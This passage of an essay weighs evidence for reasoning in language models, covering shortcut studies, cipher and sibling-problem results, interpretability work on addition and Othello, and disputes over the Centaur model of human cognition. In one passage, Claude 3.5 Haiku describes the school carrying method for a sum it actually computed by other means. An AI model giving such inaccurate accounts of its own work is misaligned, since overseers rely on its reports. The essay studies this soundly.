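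That figure covers the whole dataset. On the test set it was only 52%, so a program that followed "not" and guessed on the rest would have scored about 52%. The word alone can't explain BERT's result, and Niven and Kao say it was one of many cues. Their better evidence is that BERT still reached 71% when trained on the assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason. Adding back either the reason or the claim raised the best score by a few points, and the two gains together were enough to account for the remaining six points.

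This experiment measured the success rate of a system that can't be doing what the test is supposed to require, which disputes about capacities usually lack. The system saw neither the reason nor the claim, so it couldn't judge whether an assumption connects them, yet it scored 71%. A score of 77% is therefore poor evidence of comprehension.

BERT may still have used the argument when it was given one, and relied on the cues only when it had nothing else. To check, Niven and Kao added a copy of each test item with the claim negated and the right answer switched. For example, when the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, the right assumption becomes that every search engine redirects to it. With these copies added, each cue word appears equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's average accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, and its best run reached 53%.

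Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That seems fair for the model they trained. But they trained it on only 1,210 arguments, in which cue words often indicated the correct answer, so the result doesn't show what the same network could have learned from better examples.

### Inferring from shared words

Researchers can also use a shortcut to predict which questions a system will get wrong. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A system might get this right by understanding who paid whom, or by assuming that a sentence follows from any other sentence that contains all its words. A system using the second method would also answer that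 "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The actor was paid by the judge", which is wrong.

McCoy and colleagues tested for this rule and two narrower versions of it.

| Rule: the second sentence follows if … | First sentence | Second sentence, which doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| all its words are in the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| it is an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
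| it is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The researchers had reason to expect that models would learn the rules. In MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, 2,158 pairs fitted the word-overlap rule and only 261 contradicted it. The researchers trained four models on MNLI. One of them, BERT, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. They also wrote 30,000 new pairs from templates, and half of these pairs broke the rules.

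On the pairs that fitted the rules, the models were almost always right. On the others they mostly scored below 10%. Models that simply couldn't handle the sentences should have scored near 50%, the rate for guessing, so the very low scores are strong evidence that the models used rules of this kind. The fit wasn't perfect. BERT never correctly answered that "The judge called the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer called the judge", but 39% of the time it correctly answered that "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" doesn't imply "The actor saw the doctor".

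Difficulty doesn't explain the pattern either. People recruited online got 76% right on a sample of the new pairs, and did about equally well whether or not the second sentence followed from the first. Three linguists averaged 97%.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, most of the models did very well on the test. They then left some kinds of sentence out of the extra training to see whether the models had learned more than the templates. BERT handled some of the missing kinds, but it got 0% on pairs in which the second sentence did follow from a passive first sentence. It may have learned a new shortcut from the remaining examples, which was to answer that nothing follows from a passive.

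Both 2019 studies tested models that had been trained on a single dataset for a single task, so the quirks of that dataset could have a large effect. Current general-purpose models learn from much more varied text and then receive other kinds of training. The old scores are therefore no reason to think that a model released in 2026 relies on "not" or on shared words, though researchers could use the same designs to find out.

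### When the right answer is unlikely text

General-purpose models share a training task, predicting the next word. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used this task to predict where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would go wrong. They reasoned that a system trained to produce probable text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability doesn't affect which answer is right. It should also do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are equally complex.

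One of the tasks was a cipher in which each letter is shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12, it decoded the same message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

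| GPT-4's task | What varied | Accuracy in the more probable case | Accuracy in the less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | The decoded message | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The reversed list | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding in a cipher | The original message | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

A program that only applied the decoding rule would do equally well whatever the message said, so GPT-4 wasn't doing only that. It wasn't only producing likely text either, because nobody could guess a whole unlikely sentence 13% of the time. It must have been getting a good deal of information from the coded letters. People also read bad handwriting better when the words are predictable, and we don't conclude that they can't read. The results are better evidence of an unreliable ability, supplemented by expectations about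 what people write, than of no ability at all.

Developers have since trained models to work through problems in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model of this kind. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It did far better than earlier models on rare tasks. It scored 99.9% when forming acronyms from the second letters of words, compared with 100% from the first letters.

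Scores that high can hide a difference in difficulty. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted lists into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse alphabetical order. It also wrote much longer private reasoning for the second-letter acronyms than for ordinary ones. McCoy and colleagues think the bias towards probable text might enter as the model writes each step, or when it chooses between lines of reasoning. The model dates from September 2024, so its accuracy can't be used to estimate that of current models. Its results still show that training a model to reason can make it much better at a task without removing all the influence of next-word prediction.

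### Alice's brothers and sisters

Suppose Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too, assuming they all have the same parents. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, gave models four versions of this problem that differed only in the numbers, and ran each version at least 30 times with each wording of the instructions.

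Most models got less than 40% right. GPT-4o averaged 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%, but scores varied widely between versions of the problem. GPT-4 was nearly always right on one version and nearly always wrong on another. The researchers asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has and how many girls there are, to check whether the models had trouble with the separate parts of the problem. The models did well on these questions, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared, so neither the arithmetic nor the vocabulary of families was the obstacle.

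A score on a single version could therefore have been badly misleading. Chance matches between the numbers can make this worse, since a model that mistakenly gave the number of brothers would still be marked correct whenever Alice had exactly one more brother than sisters. Nezhurina and colleagues found responses from the weaker models in which several mistakes happened to produce the right number, and they corrected the scores by hand. When the better models answered correctly, their written reasoning was usually correct too.

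The researchers also tested models trained to reason, using a problem about friends instead of siblings. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems, but 59% on the friends problem, and its score varied widely between versions of that problem. One 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends problem. The paper appeared in January 2026, but none of the models in its main results is newer than mid-2025. Two of the strongest, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged over 70% across the friends problem and two harder ones, and their scores varied only a little between versions. The researchers couldn't rule out contamination for these two models.

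Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the uneven results to a failure to see that the versions have the same structure. That description seems right, but it doesn't explain what the models were doing instead, or why they failed with some numbers and succeeded with others. Unlike the word-overlap rule, it couldn't have predicted which versions GPT-4 would get wrong. The results are good evidence that many models couldn't solve the problem reliably, but weaker evidence that the models' correct answers came from something other than reasoning. The researchers themselves say that the reasoning can work but is fragile, and they acknowledge that their problems aren't very diverse.

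### One pattern, two conclusions

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), who made the argument about Ann's lunch and Sam's dinner, offer a more specific proposal in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*. They describe two simple mechanisms that other researchers found in language models. One identifies the names in a text, discounts any that have been repeated and produces the one that is left. The other finds where a word appeared earlier and copies what came after it.

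Suppose a text reads "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore". Ann's name occurs twice, so the first mechanism produces "Sam", and the second adds "made dinner", which gives a valid conclusion. If the middle sentence is "Sam made dinner", the same steps produce "Ann had lunch", which affirms the consequent. Neither mechanism encodes what "if" means. The two mechanisms would also give valid conclusions from "either … or", "and" and "if and only if", so a tester who tried only examples with valid results could easily believe that the model had learned several rules of logic.

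Chan and colleagues then gave 7,600 valid prompts and 7,600 invalid ones to 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the models usually produced the predicted ending for both kinds. A few did so less often with the invalid prompts because they tended to mix up the tenses or the meals and wrote that Ann had dinner, not because they had spotted the fallacy.

The researchers didn't look inside these 13 models to check that the two mechanisms were at work. Concluding that they were just because the outputs matched would itself be affirming the consequent. The outputs do support the proposal, because a system that drew only valid conclusions wouldn't have completed the invalid prompts. However, a reasoner who often commits this fallacy would also have completed both valid and invalid prompts. Chan and colleagues reply that a base model's training gives no reason to assume that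 it is trying to reason correctly. Even good textbooks include wrong answers to explain what is wrong with them.

This reply applies only to base models. Developers train most public models further on examples of instructions carried out successfully, or reward them for correct answers. The training text marks where an instruction ends and a response begins, and the response is nearly always meant to be a good one. Chan and colleagues accept that correctness is then a fair standard, and say that nobody should assume a base model's biases and mechanisms survive this training. A mechanism that produces invalid conclusions as readily as valid ones would lose reward on the invalid ones, so training could change it.

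That doesn't show that training does change it, or that it leads to reasoning rather than a better collection of shortcuts. The results for o1-preview suggest that some effects of the first stage can persist. The boundary is also less sharp than the argument suggests, because developers sometimes mix instructions and worked answers into the first stage, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Their argument does rule out presenting a result from a base model as a finding about language models in general.

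### "Just statistics"

People often make the much broader claim that a language model can't reason or understand because it is just doing statistics or predicting the next word. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, which is denying that a system has a capacity merely because it can also be truly described in simpler terms. A piano is a set of hammers that strike strings, but it can still produce harmony. To conclude from the simpler description that a system lacks a capacity, a critic needs evidence that a system of that kind couldn't have it.

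Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) criticise the same habit in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, calling it "Justaism", a term they take from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They point out that if an LLM is "just a next-token predictor", then humans are "just next-child producers", since evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. A simple objective can produce a complicated system. Prediction is also central to some prominent theories of how the brain works, and few people take this to show that humans don't think.

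The comparison with evolution counts against the claim that a simple training objective must produce a simple system. It doesn't show that next-token prediction produced reasoning, and Hussain and colleagues don't say it did. They allow that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than a corpus of online text, and better suited to producing minds. They add that "just a next-token predictor" is now often an inaccurate description of training, because most current models also learn from human feedback or from rewards for correct answers.

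A second form of Justaism is "it's just a machine". If only humans can have cognition by definition, the argument is valid, but it follows from the definition rather than from any fact about machines. A milder version sets a high standard of evidence because people are too ready to see thought in simple programs. Hussain and colleagues agree that this is a danger, but answer that people have also long underrated other animals. They don't apply the term "Justaism" to studies of particular weaknesses, such as *Embers of Autoregression*, or to arguments like Searle's, which give a reason why programs can't understand.

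They recommend settling questions about cognition with clear empirical benchmarks. This brings back the original difficulty, because a benchmark score has to be interpreted. A score of 77% on the argument test looked like comprehension until researchers removed the arguments from the test.

### What a rival explanation has to predict

The word-overlap rule can compete with the claim that a model understands the sentences, because the rule gives a definite answer for any two sentences. "It's just statistics" also sounds like a rival explanation of the model's success, but it gives no particular answer. Someone who holds this view can say that the statistics were good enough if the model succeeds and not good enough if it fails. A claim that fits every result equally well can't gain support from any of them. Roberts and Pashler made this criticism of theories that could fit any data.

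A shortcut is a credible rival explanation only if it would produce correct answers at about the rate the system does and the system could plausibly have learned it. "Not" alone fails the first condition, since a program relying on it would get only about 52% of the test items right, whereas BERT reached 71% with the full set of cues in the assumptions. A model would likely learn the overlap rule from MNLI, where McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that fit the rule and 261 that contradict it. Roitblat, however, hasn't shown that any corpus links councilmen with fear.

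The critic's explanation must also predict some answers that differ from those the capacity would produce, and the critic should say on which questions before seeing the results. The critic needn't predict total failure. *Embers of Autoregression* predicted only that accuracy would fall as the right answer became less probable, but a program that applied the cipher's rule perfectly would show no fall. If the explanation and the capacity would lead to the same answers on every question, further testing can't distinguish them.

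Roitblat says that models' success on story problems can be explained by the presence of the same or similar problems in their training data. If "similar" means problems with the same steps and different numbers, this explanation competes with one that credits the models with a cognitive capacity, because it predicts that they will have trouble when the steps change. It predicts nothing, and so doesn't compete, if "similar" covers any problem that a model turns out to solve.

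People don't have to believe in a capacity just because nobody has named a rival explanation. Before Pfungst's experiments, a sceptic who suspected that Hans was picking up some unknown cue was right, even though they couldn't have said what the cue was. A sceptic like this can reasonably assign some probability to explanations nobody has thought of, especially when the system is unfamiliar. But they can't claim to have explained the success, and that probability should shrink as the model passes tests on which the likelier shortcuts would fail.

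Critics can also repair a rival explanation after each failure. If the formula for Maya's apples breaks down when she eats one, they can propose that the model uses a formula with an extra term, and then one that ignores irrelevant remarks about small kiwis. This is legitimate for a while, because each version makes new predictions. But if the proposed procedure eventually picks out the relevant facts in any new problem and combines them correctly, it will give the same answers as reasoning would. The critic then has to argue either that following such a procedure isn't reasoning or that the model isn't following it, and more correct answers won't settle either point.

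## Whether evidence from inside the system settles the question

Two different procedures can give the same answer to every question a tester thinks of asking, so telling them apart eventually requires looking at the procedures themselves. This is easier with a language model than with a person, because anyone who has a copy of the model can record every number it computes while answering, change some of those numbers and run the same question again.

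### Probing and intervention

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict a fact about the text from these numbers. They record the activations for thousands of texts where they already know the fact, fit the probe to most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about the fact.

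The model may never use the information a probe finds in it. A flexible probe can also learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave words random labels, which a model can't have been representing, and found that flexible probes could learn those labels too.

Intervention means changing a model's activations while it runs and observing what happens to the output. It supports causal claims because the experimenter sets the supposed cause, so the output can't be tracking it merely because something else drives both. This is also why Pfungst learned so much by staying bent over until Hans had tapped 14.

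Kenneth Li and colleagues used both methods in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello to predict legal next moves. The training data did not describe the board, but a probe could still read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate below 2%, compared with about 25% for an untrained network of the same design. The researchers then edited the activations so that the probe read a different piece on one square. The network's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the edited board, even when no real game could have reached that position. This is strong evidence against the explanation that the network had only learned which moves tend to follow which.

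Interventions can also mislead, because an edit may change more than the researcher intended or put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

### How language models add

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using units that are easier to interpret, called features. They traced which features affected which others, then tested the resulting diagram by intervening in the original model.

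When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" leading to a feature for "a sum of about 92". The other finds only the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to "ends in 5". Together these determine the answer, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer has to be 95.

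When asked how it got 95, the model gave the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and add the tens. The researchers found no sign of that method in the calculation. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to do addition by whatever means produced the right next word. Its explanation is itself an output, so even a correct-sounding one is weak evidence of how it reached the answer.

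Some of what models report about themselves depends on their internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the activations for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it hardly ever claimed to notice one when he had inserted nothing. Because he controlled the activations, this is better evidence of introspection than any fluent self-description, though the ability it suggests is very unreliable.

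Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic in several open models, including Llama 3 8B, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found units that respond to simple patterns, such as an operand or a result falling within a certain range, and that make a set of matching answers more probable. The right answer gets the most support from these units combined, although no single unit picks it out. When the researchers switched off the units whose patterns matched a problem, accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of other units. They call the models' method a "bag of heuristics", and argue that it is neither a general algorithm nor a memory of past sums.

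Even with full access to a model's internals, researchers have described the same calculation differently. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), studied some of the same models and concluded that the models place numbers on a helix and add by combining angles. Both descriptions might be right at different levels of detail.

These studies do rule some things out. A table of every sum of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, whereas a table of last digits needs only 100, so Haiku isn't just looking up whole sums. It doesn't use the school method for these sums either. Whether it can add depends on what the claim covers. The school method works for numbers of any length, and nothing in the two paths guarantees that they do. Someone who means only that the model can add two-digit numbers is right. (Lindsey and colleagues say that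 their tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so addition is one of its better cases.)

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The Othello network developed a usable record of the board. Keyon Vafa and colleagues report a less favorable result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next, and its predictions were very accurate, including for systems it hadn't seen.

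According to Newton, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers tested whether the network relied on anything like this by training it a little further to output the force on a planet. A network that had organised its predictions around gravity should have learned this easily, but this one gave poor answers. The researchers then had a program search for a formula that fitted the forces it predicted. The resulting formula made no physical sense, and a different sample of solar systems produced a different formula.

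Kepler also predicted orbits well without a law of gravity, so the result shouldn't be surprising. A planet follows a smooth, repeating curve, which can be continued without knowing about forces. Even before the test, then, good predictions were about as likely whether or not the network had found Newton's law (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so they were little evidence that it had. The test measures what the network generalises from after some extra training, so it could miss the law if the law is present in a form that this training didn't draw on. But the burden of proof is then on anyone who claims that the network contains the law.

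### Affirming the consequent with representations

Suppose someone argues from the Othello result as follows:

1. If the network understood Othello, it would keep track of the board.
2. The network keeps track of the board.
3. Therefore, the network understands Othello.

Inferring understanding from an internal representation has the same invalid form as inferring it from a score on word problems. Li's network keeps track of the board, but it was not trained to win. A program that referees online Othello games also keeps track of the board, and nobody thinks it understands the game.

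This inference can be repaired in the same ways. The finding supports the conclusion to the extent that systems without the capacity would be unlikely to have the representation. Comparing the network with an untrained one is a start, but it is a very undemanding test, much like comparing a pupil's exam result with guessing. An intervention can also show that the representation contributes to the answers, but not whether a system that uses a representation in this way thereby understands or reasons.

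The argument also has a negative version, which is valid: if the model could add, it would carry the one; it doesn't carry the one; so it can't add. The first premise is questionable, since carrying is only one way to add. Most of the dispute over a model called Centaur is about premises of this kind.

### What Centaur does

In the 2025 paper *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues presented Centaur as a model that can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments into text, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, and called the collection Psych-101. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on it, only to predict what participants chose. The training adjusted a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the number in Llama itself.

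The measure was the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made. Lower scores are better. With two options, guessing scores log 2, or about 0.69. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the actual choice.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
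| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments for which Binz and colleagues had one. It also produced human-like behaviour when it played through a task with its own choices fed back to it. Binz and colleagues also report that it predicted people's choices in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%, and that its uncertainty about a choice correlated with how long people took to make it.

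These predictions are impressive, and stored answers can't explain all of them, because the participants and some of the experiments were new. Researchers disagree about what else the predictions show. Binz and colleagues describe a model that predicts behaviour across many settings as a first step towards a unified theory of cognition, and they call Centaur a "foundation model of human cognition". *Not Even Wrong*, a critique published the same year (2025), calls this a category error. It argues that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of cognition and is on its way to being a unified model of behaviour without cognition. It also predicts that Centaur would model almost any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not people had produced it.

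Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur on things people can't do. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, when people commonly manage about seven, and that Bowers' team could prompt it to respond in a "superhuman" time of one millisecond. O'Grady (2025), reporting for *Science*, notes that, for such reasons, critics doubt Centaur's results will generalise. The digit recall is good evidence against a human-like short-term memory, because a system with one would have forgotten most of the digits. It is much weaker evidence about whether Centaur predicts choices well on tasks closer to its training.

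Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) raise a more radical objection in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*. They imagine a demon that can write a complete description of any task, including the procedure the agent uses, and compare it with any other. The demon would find that in every Centaur experiment the model takes in a string of text and outputs the next piece, so the two experiments in each of the 12,720 pairs count as the same task. On this view, Centaur only guesses how a story about someone in an experiment continues, and never takes part in an experiment itself.

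The point about the story is fair and explains why a good guess needn't involve doing what the participant did. But the demon counts tasks too coarsely. By its standard, a model that translates a poem and one that proves a theorem are doing the same task, and a person's whole life is the single task of turning sensations into muscle movements. The demon's count also depends on stopping the description at "runs the network once". Inside Haiku, features for last digits are active during sums and have no role in most other text, so a demon that examined the network in more detail might well find different procedures for different experiments.

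### LAPITHS and the two-step task

The most detailed challenge is the LAPITHS framework. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) accuse Centaur's defenders of the ascription fallacy, a term they take from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc. They describe it as inferring a human-like mechanism from matching outputs, then using the theory that explains the human outputs to explain the system's. They think a good fit is especially uninformative in Centaur's case because its developers trained it to fit.

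They tested this on the two-step task, one of the experiments behind Binz and colleagues' strongest claims. A player picks one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The player then picks one of two aliens, whose chances of giving treasure change slowly. Suppose a rocket lands on the planet it visits less often and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats rewarded choices ("model-free" learning) will take the same rocket again. A player who considers where the rockets usually go ("model-based" learning) will switch to the other rocket, which flies to that planet more often. People mix the two strategies, and so does Centaur when it plays.

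Da Pelo and colleagues let five general-purpose models that had not been trained on Psych-101 consult a file about the task. The table compares the models' scores with those Binz and colleagues published for the version with a new story.

| System | Negative log-likelihood | Typical probability given to the human choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the file | 0.54 | 58% |
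| GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the file | 0.55 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the file | 0.56 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the file | 0.58 | 56% |
| Specialised cognitive model | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without the training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Maverick, current rewards removed from the file | 0.669 | 51% |
| GPT-5.1, current rewards removed from the file | 0.688 | 50% |

In an approximate test, the gap between Centaur and Maverick was not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.095), but the other four gaps were. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that Centaur's fit is neither unique nor a sign of human-like mechanisms.

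The last two rows badly weaken this comparison. The file given to each model identified which aliens would give treasure on the current trial, which human players had to guess from experience. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed that information, the fit fell almost to chance. They report this openly and call the result sensitive to what the file contains. But it means the five models didn't match Centaur on the same problem. A system given this information can agree with players fairly often just by choosing the treasure, since players are looking for treasure too.

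The comparison also has smaller problems. It rests on only 300 decisions, which may be too few to show a small difference. Binz and colleagues took probabilities directly from Centaur, while Da Pelo and colleagues estimated them from each model's 150 replies per decision. They collected those replies at a setting that normally makes a model give its most probable reply every time, so the proportions may be a poor guide to the underlying probabilities. Da Pelo and colleagues say the figures aren't strictly comparable.

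The argument from response times is stronger. Centaur's uncertainty is calculated from the probabilities it gives to each choice. If those probabilities match people's, and people take longer over uncertain choices, then the match with response times follows. It therefore adds little to the evidence from Centaur's predictions of people's choices.

### The brain-imaging comparison

Binz and colleagues also claimed that training on behaviour made Centaur's activations more like activity in human brains. They used scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a formula that predicted brain activity from a model's activations. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's, with a peak correlation that Da Pelo and colleagues give as about 0.37. In a second set of scans, of people reading sentences, the advantage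 was tiny and wasn't significant for any single layer.

Inferring a shared mental process from this correlation would be the kind of reverse inference Poldrack criticized. The model and the players certainly share the task, and that alone could make their internal states correlate. Binz and colleagues' comparison with Llama helps a little, because Llama read the same text. It shows that the extra training made a difference, but not that it made the model work as the brain does.

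Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show how easy such correlations are to produce. They asked language models to print an activity value for each of 14 brain regions at every decision, and compared these values with real scans. The average correlation was 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.86 for GPT-5.1.

However, these correlations measure how activity differs between regions, whereas Binz and colleagues predicted how activity within a region varied from one moment to the next, which is much harder. The instructions also included an example of typical values for the 14 regions. If some regions are always more active than others during this task, a program that printed the example every time would also get a high correlation, without using any information about the particular decision. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of correlations can't be compared,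 and that theirs may partly reflect the example. Their experiment is a reason to be cautious about correlations across regions, but it doesn't change what can be concluded from the 0.37 correlation.

### The Minimal Cognitive Grid

The remaining part of LAPITHS, the Minimal Cognitive Grid, is meant to score mechanism directly. The grid, which Antonio Lieto introduced in 2021, rates a system on how far its internal workings follow a theory of how people do the task, how many kinds of task it covers, and how closely its performance matches people's.

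For the two-step task, Da Pelo and colleagues take four requirements from theories of human learning. Centaur fails to learn by adjusting itself after each reward, because its parameters are fixed once training ends (weight 1/3). It has no explicit mechanism for working out a rocket's value from where the rocket usually goes (1/3). Its memory lacks the human limit of three or four items (1/6). It does keep information available between the first choice and the reward (1/6). The structural score is therefore *S* = 1/6, or 0.17. The functional score is the remainder, 0.83, and the ratio of the two is

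0.83 / (0.17 + 0.01) ≈ 4.72,

where the 0.01 prevents division by zero. Rescaled so that higher means more human-like, this becomes 1 / (1 + 4.72) ≈ 0.17. Centaur gets 0.37 for generality, with no credit for vision or movement, and 0.96 for matching human performance. Structure counts for half of the total:

0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 ≈ 0.42.

Changing the weights by 30% moves the total between 0.32 and 0.51, so the verdict doesn't depend on their exact values. The scores of zero matter far more. Centaur gets a zero for model-based evaluation because its architecture contains no explicit table of where the rockets go. But the Othello network's architecture contains no board either, and the network learned to represent one during training. Da Pelo and colleagues grant that Centaur's behaviour is consistent with model-based learning, but they didn't probe its activations for the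 rockets' probabilities or edit them to see whether its choices changed. Until someone runs these tests, the score should be recorded as unknown. The zero for learning is also debatable, because the criterion requires changes to the parameters, and a language model can adapt to earlier rewards through its activations alone.

The grid also rewards something other than capacity. A short program that carries out the standard theory of the two-step task and can do nothing else would meet every requirement except perhaps the memory limit, for a rescaled structural score of about 0.83. Even with zero for generality and no credit for human-like errors, its total would be about 0.54, well above Centaur's. That ranking is sensible if the aim is to explain how people play the game, which is what Da Pelo and colleagues built the grid for, but it would be strange as a ranking of how much each system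 can do.

The Centaur team doesn't seem to have engaged with these objections in much detail in public. Binz told *Science* that researchers could use the model to try out experiments on a computer before running them with people, or to develop new theories. Neither use requires the model to work as people do. Live Science asked the team about a different critique, which attributed Centaur's success to memorised patterns, but had received no reply when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking*.

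### Whether a capacity needs a human-like mechanism

Da Pelo and colleagues compare systems like Centaur to an aeroplane, which doesn't fly the way a bird does and so can't explain how birds fly. The comparison is good, but an aeroplane does fly. If flying is the capacity, the difference in mechanism is no reason to deny that the aeroplane has it. Block made the same point about intelligence with his Martians.

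Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models as cognitive science theories*, argue that prediction matters more than explanation even when the purpose is to study people, and that a model that matches people's pattern of performance on many tasks can reasonably be used to predict their performance on another. They warn that this depends on how researchers translate a model's outputs into human measures. For instance, researchers commonly assume that people take longer to read a word when a model assigns it a lower probability, and a match that relies on such a link may explain nothing about reading. Their argument supports using Centaur to forecast behavior, but accurately predicting what people will do in a memory test doesn't mean that Centaur has a human memory.

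Requiring a human-like mechanism also assumes that someone knows what the human mechanism is. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, used a task of learning a made-up word from examples, such as "wudsy" for objects that are blue or small but not both. The best existing account of how people do this was a family of Bayesian models with logical concepts such as "and", "or" and "not" built in. Language models, which have no such concepts built in, fitted people's behaviour at least as well and made different predictions about which rules people infer. Loo and colleagues suggest that language models may embody a new theory of human logical concepts.

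The fit can show only that they *may*, for the same reasons that apply to Centaur. But the result also counts against the grid. If the grid's requirements for rule learning had come from the Bayesian theory, a language model would have scored badly for departing from that theory, even though the theory fits people no better than the model does.

Da Pelo and colleagues propose a "minimal cognitive core" that apes might share, rather than requiring a copy of the human mind. It consists of integrated perception, inference that responds to feedback and context, and action in a continuous loop with perception. Requiring this core is more reasonable than requiring a memory limit of four items, but it would still deny cognition to any system that only reads and writes text, however the system worked inside. It isn't obvious why capacities such as arithmetic or logical reasoning should require perception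 and action.

For many capacities, the mechanism matters mainly because it determines what the system will do on problems nobody has tried. If Haiku's rough estimate were off by ten, its last-digit path would still supply the right final digit, so it would probably give an answer such as 85 or 105 for 36 plus 59. A network that predicts orbits by continuing curves, without a law of force, may fail when a new planet passes close by. Both predictions are about the system's own abilities, and testing them doesn't require knowing how people add or how Newton thought.

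## What failures show: the dispute over theory-of-mind tests

The argument from a failed test to a missing capacity is a modus tollens, so it is at least valid. But its first premise, "if the model can reason, it will solve the word problems", is hardly ever true as it stands. A model that can reason may still fail because the instructions confused it, or because the tester's software accepted only one format for the answers. Whoever uses the premise is relying on auxiliary assumptions, which are further conditions that must hold before a capacity shows in performance. With two of them written in, the argument runs:

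1. If the model can reason, has grasped the instructions and can answer in the required format, it will solve the problems.
2. It doesn't solve them.
3. Therefore, it can't reason, or it hasn't grasped the instructions, or it can't answer in the required format.

To conclude that the model can't reason, the tester also has to show that it grasped the instructions and could use the format.

The same point holds for probabilities. Suppose half of all models can reason, and 90% of those pass the test, along with 10% of the others. A failure then lowers the probability that a model can reason from 0.5 to 0.1. But if half of the models that can reason fail because they misread the instructions, the share of them that pass drops to 45%, and a failure lowers the probability only to 0.38.

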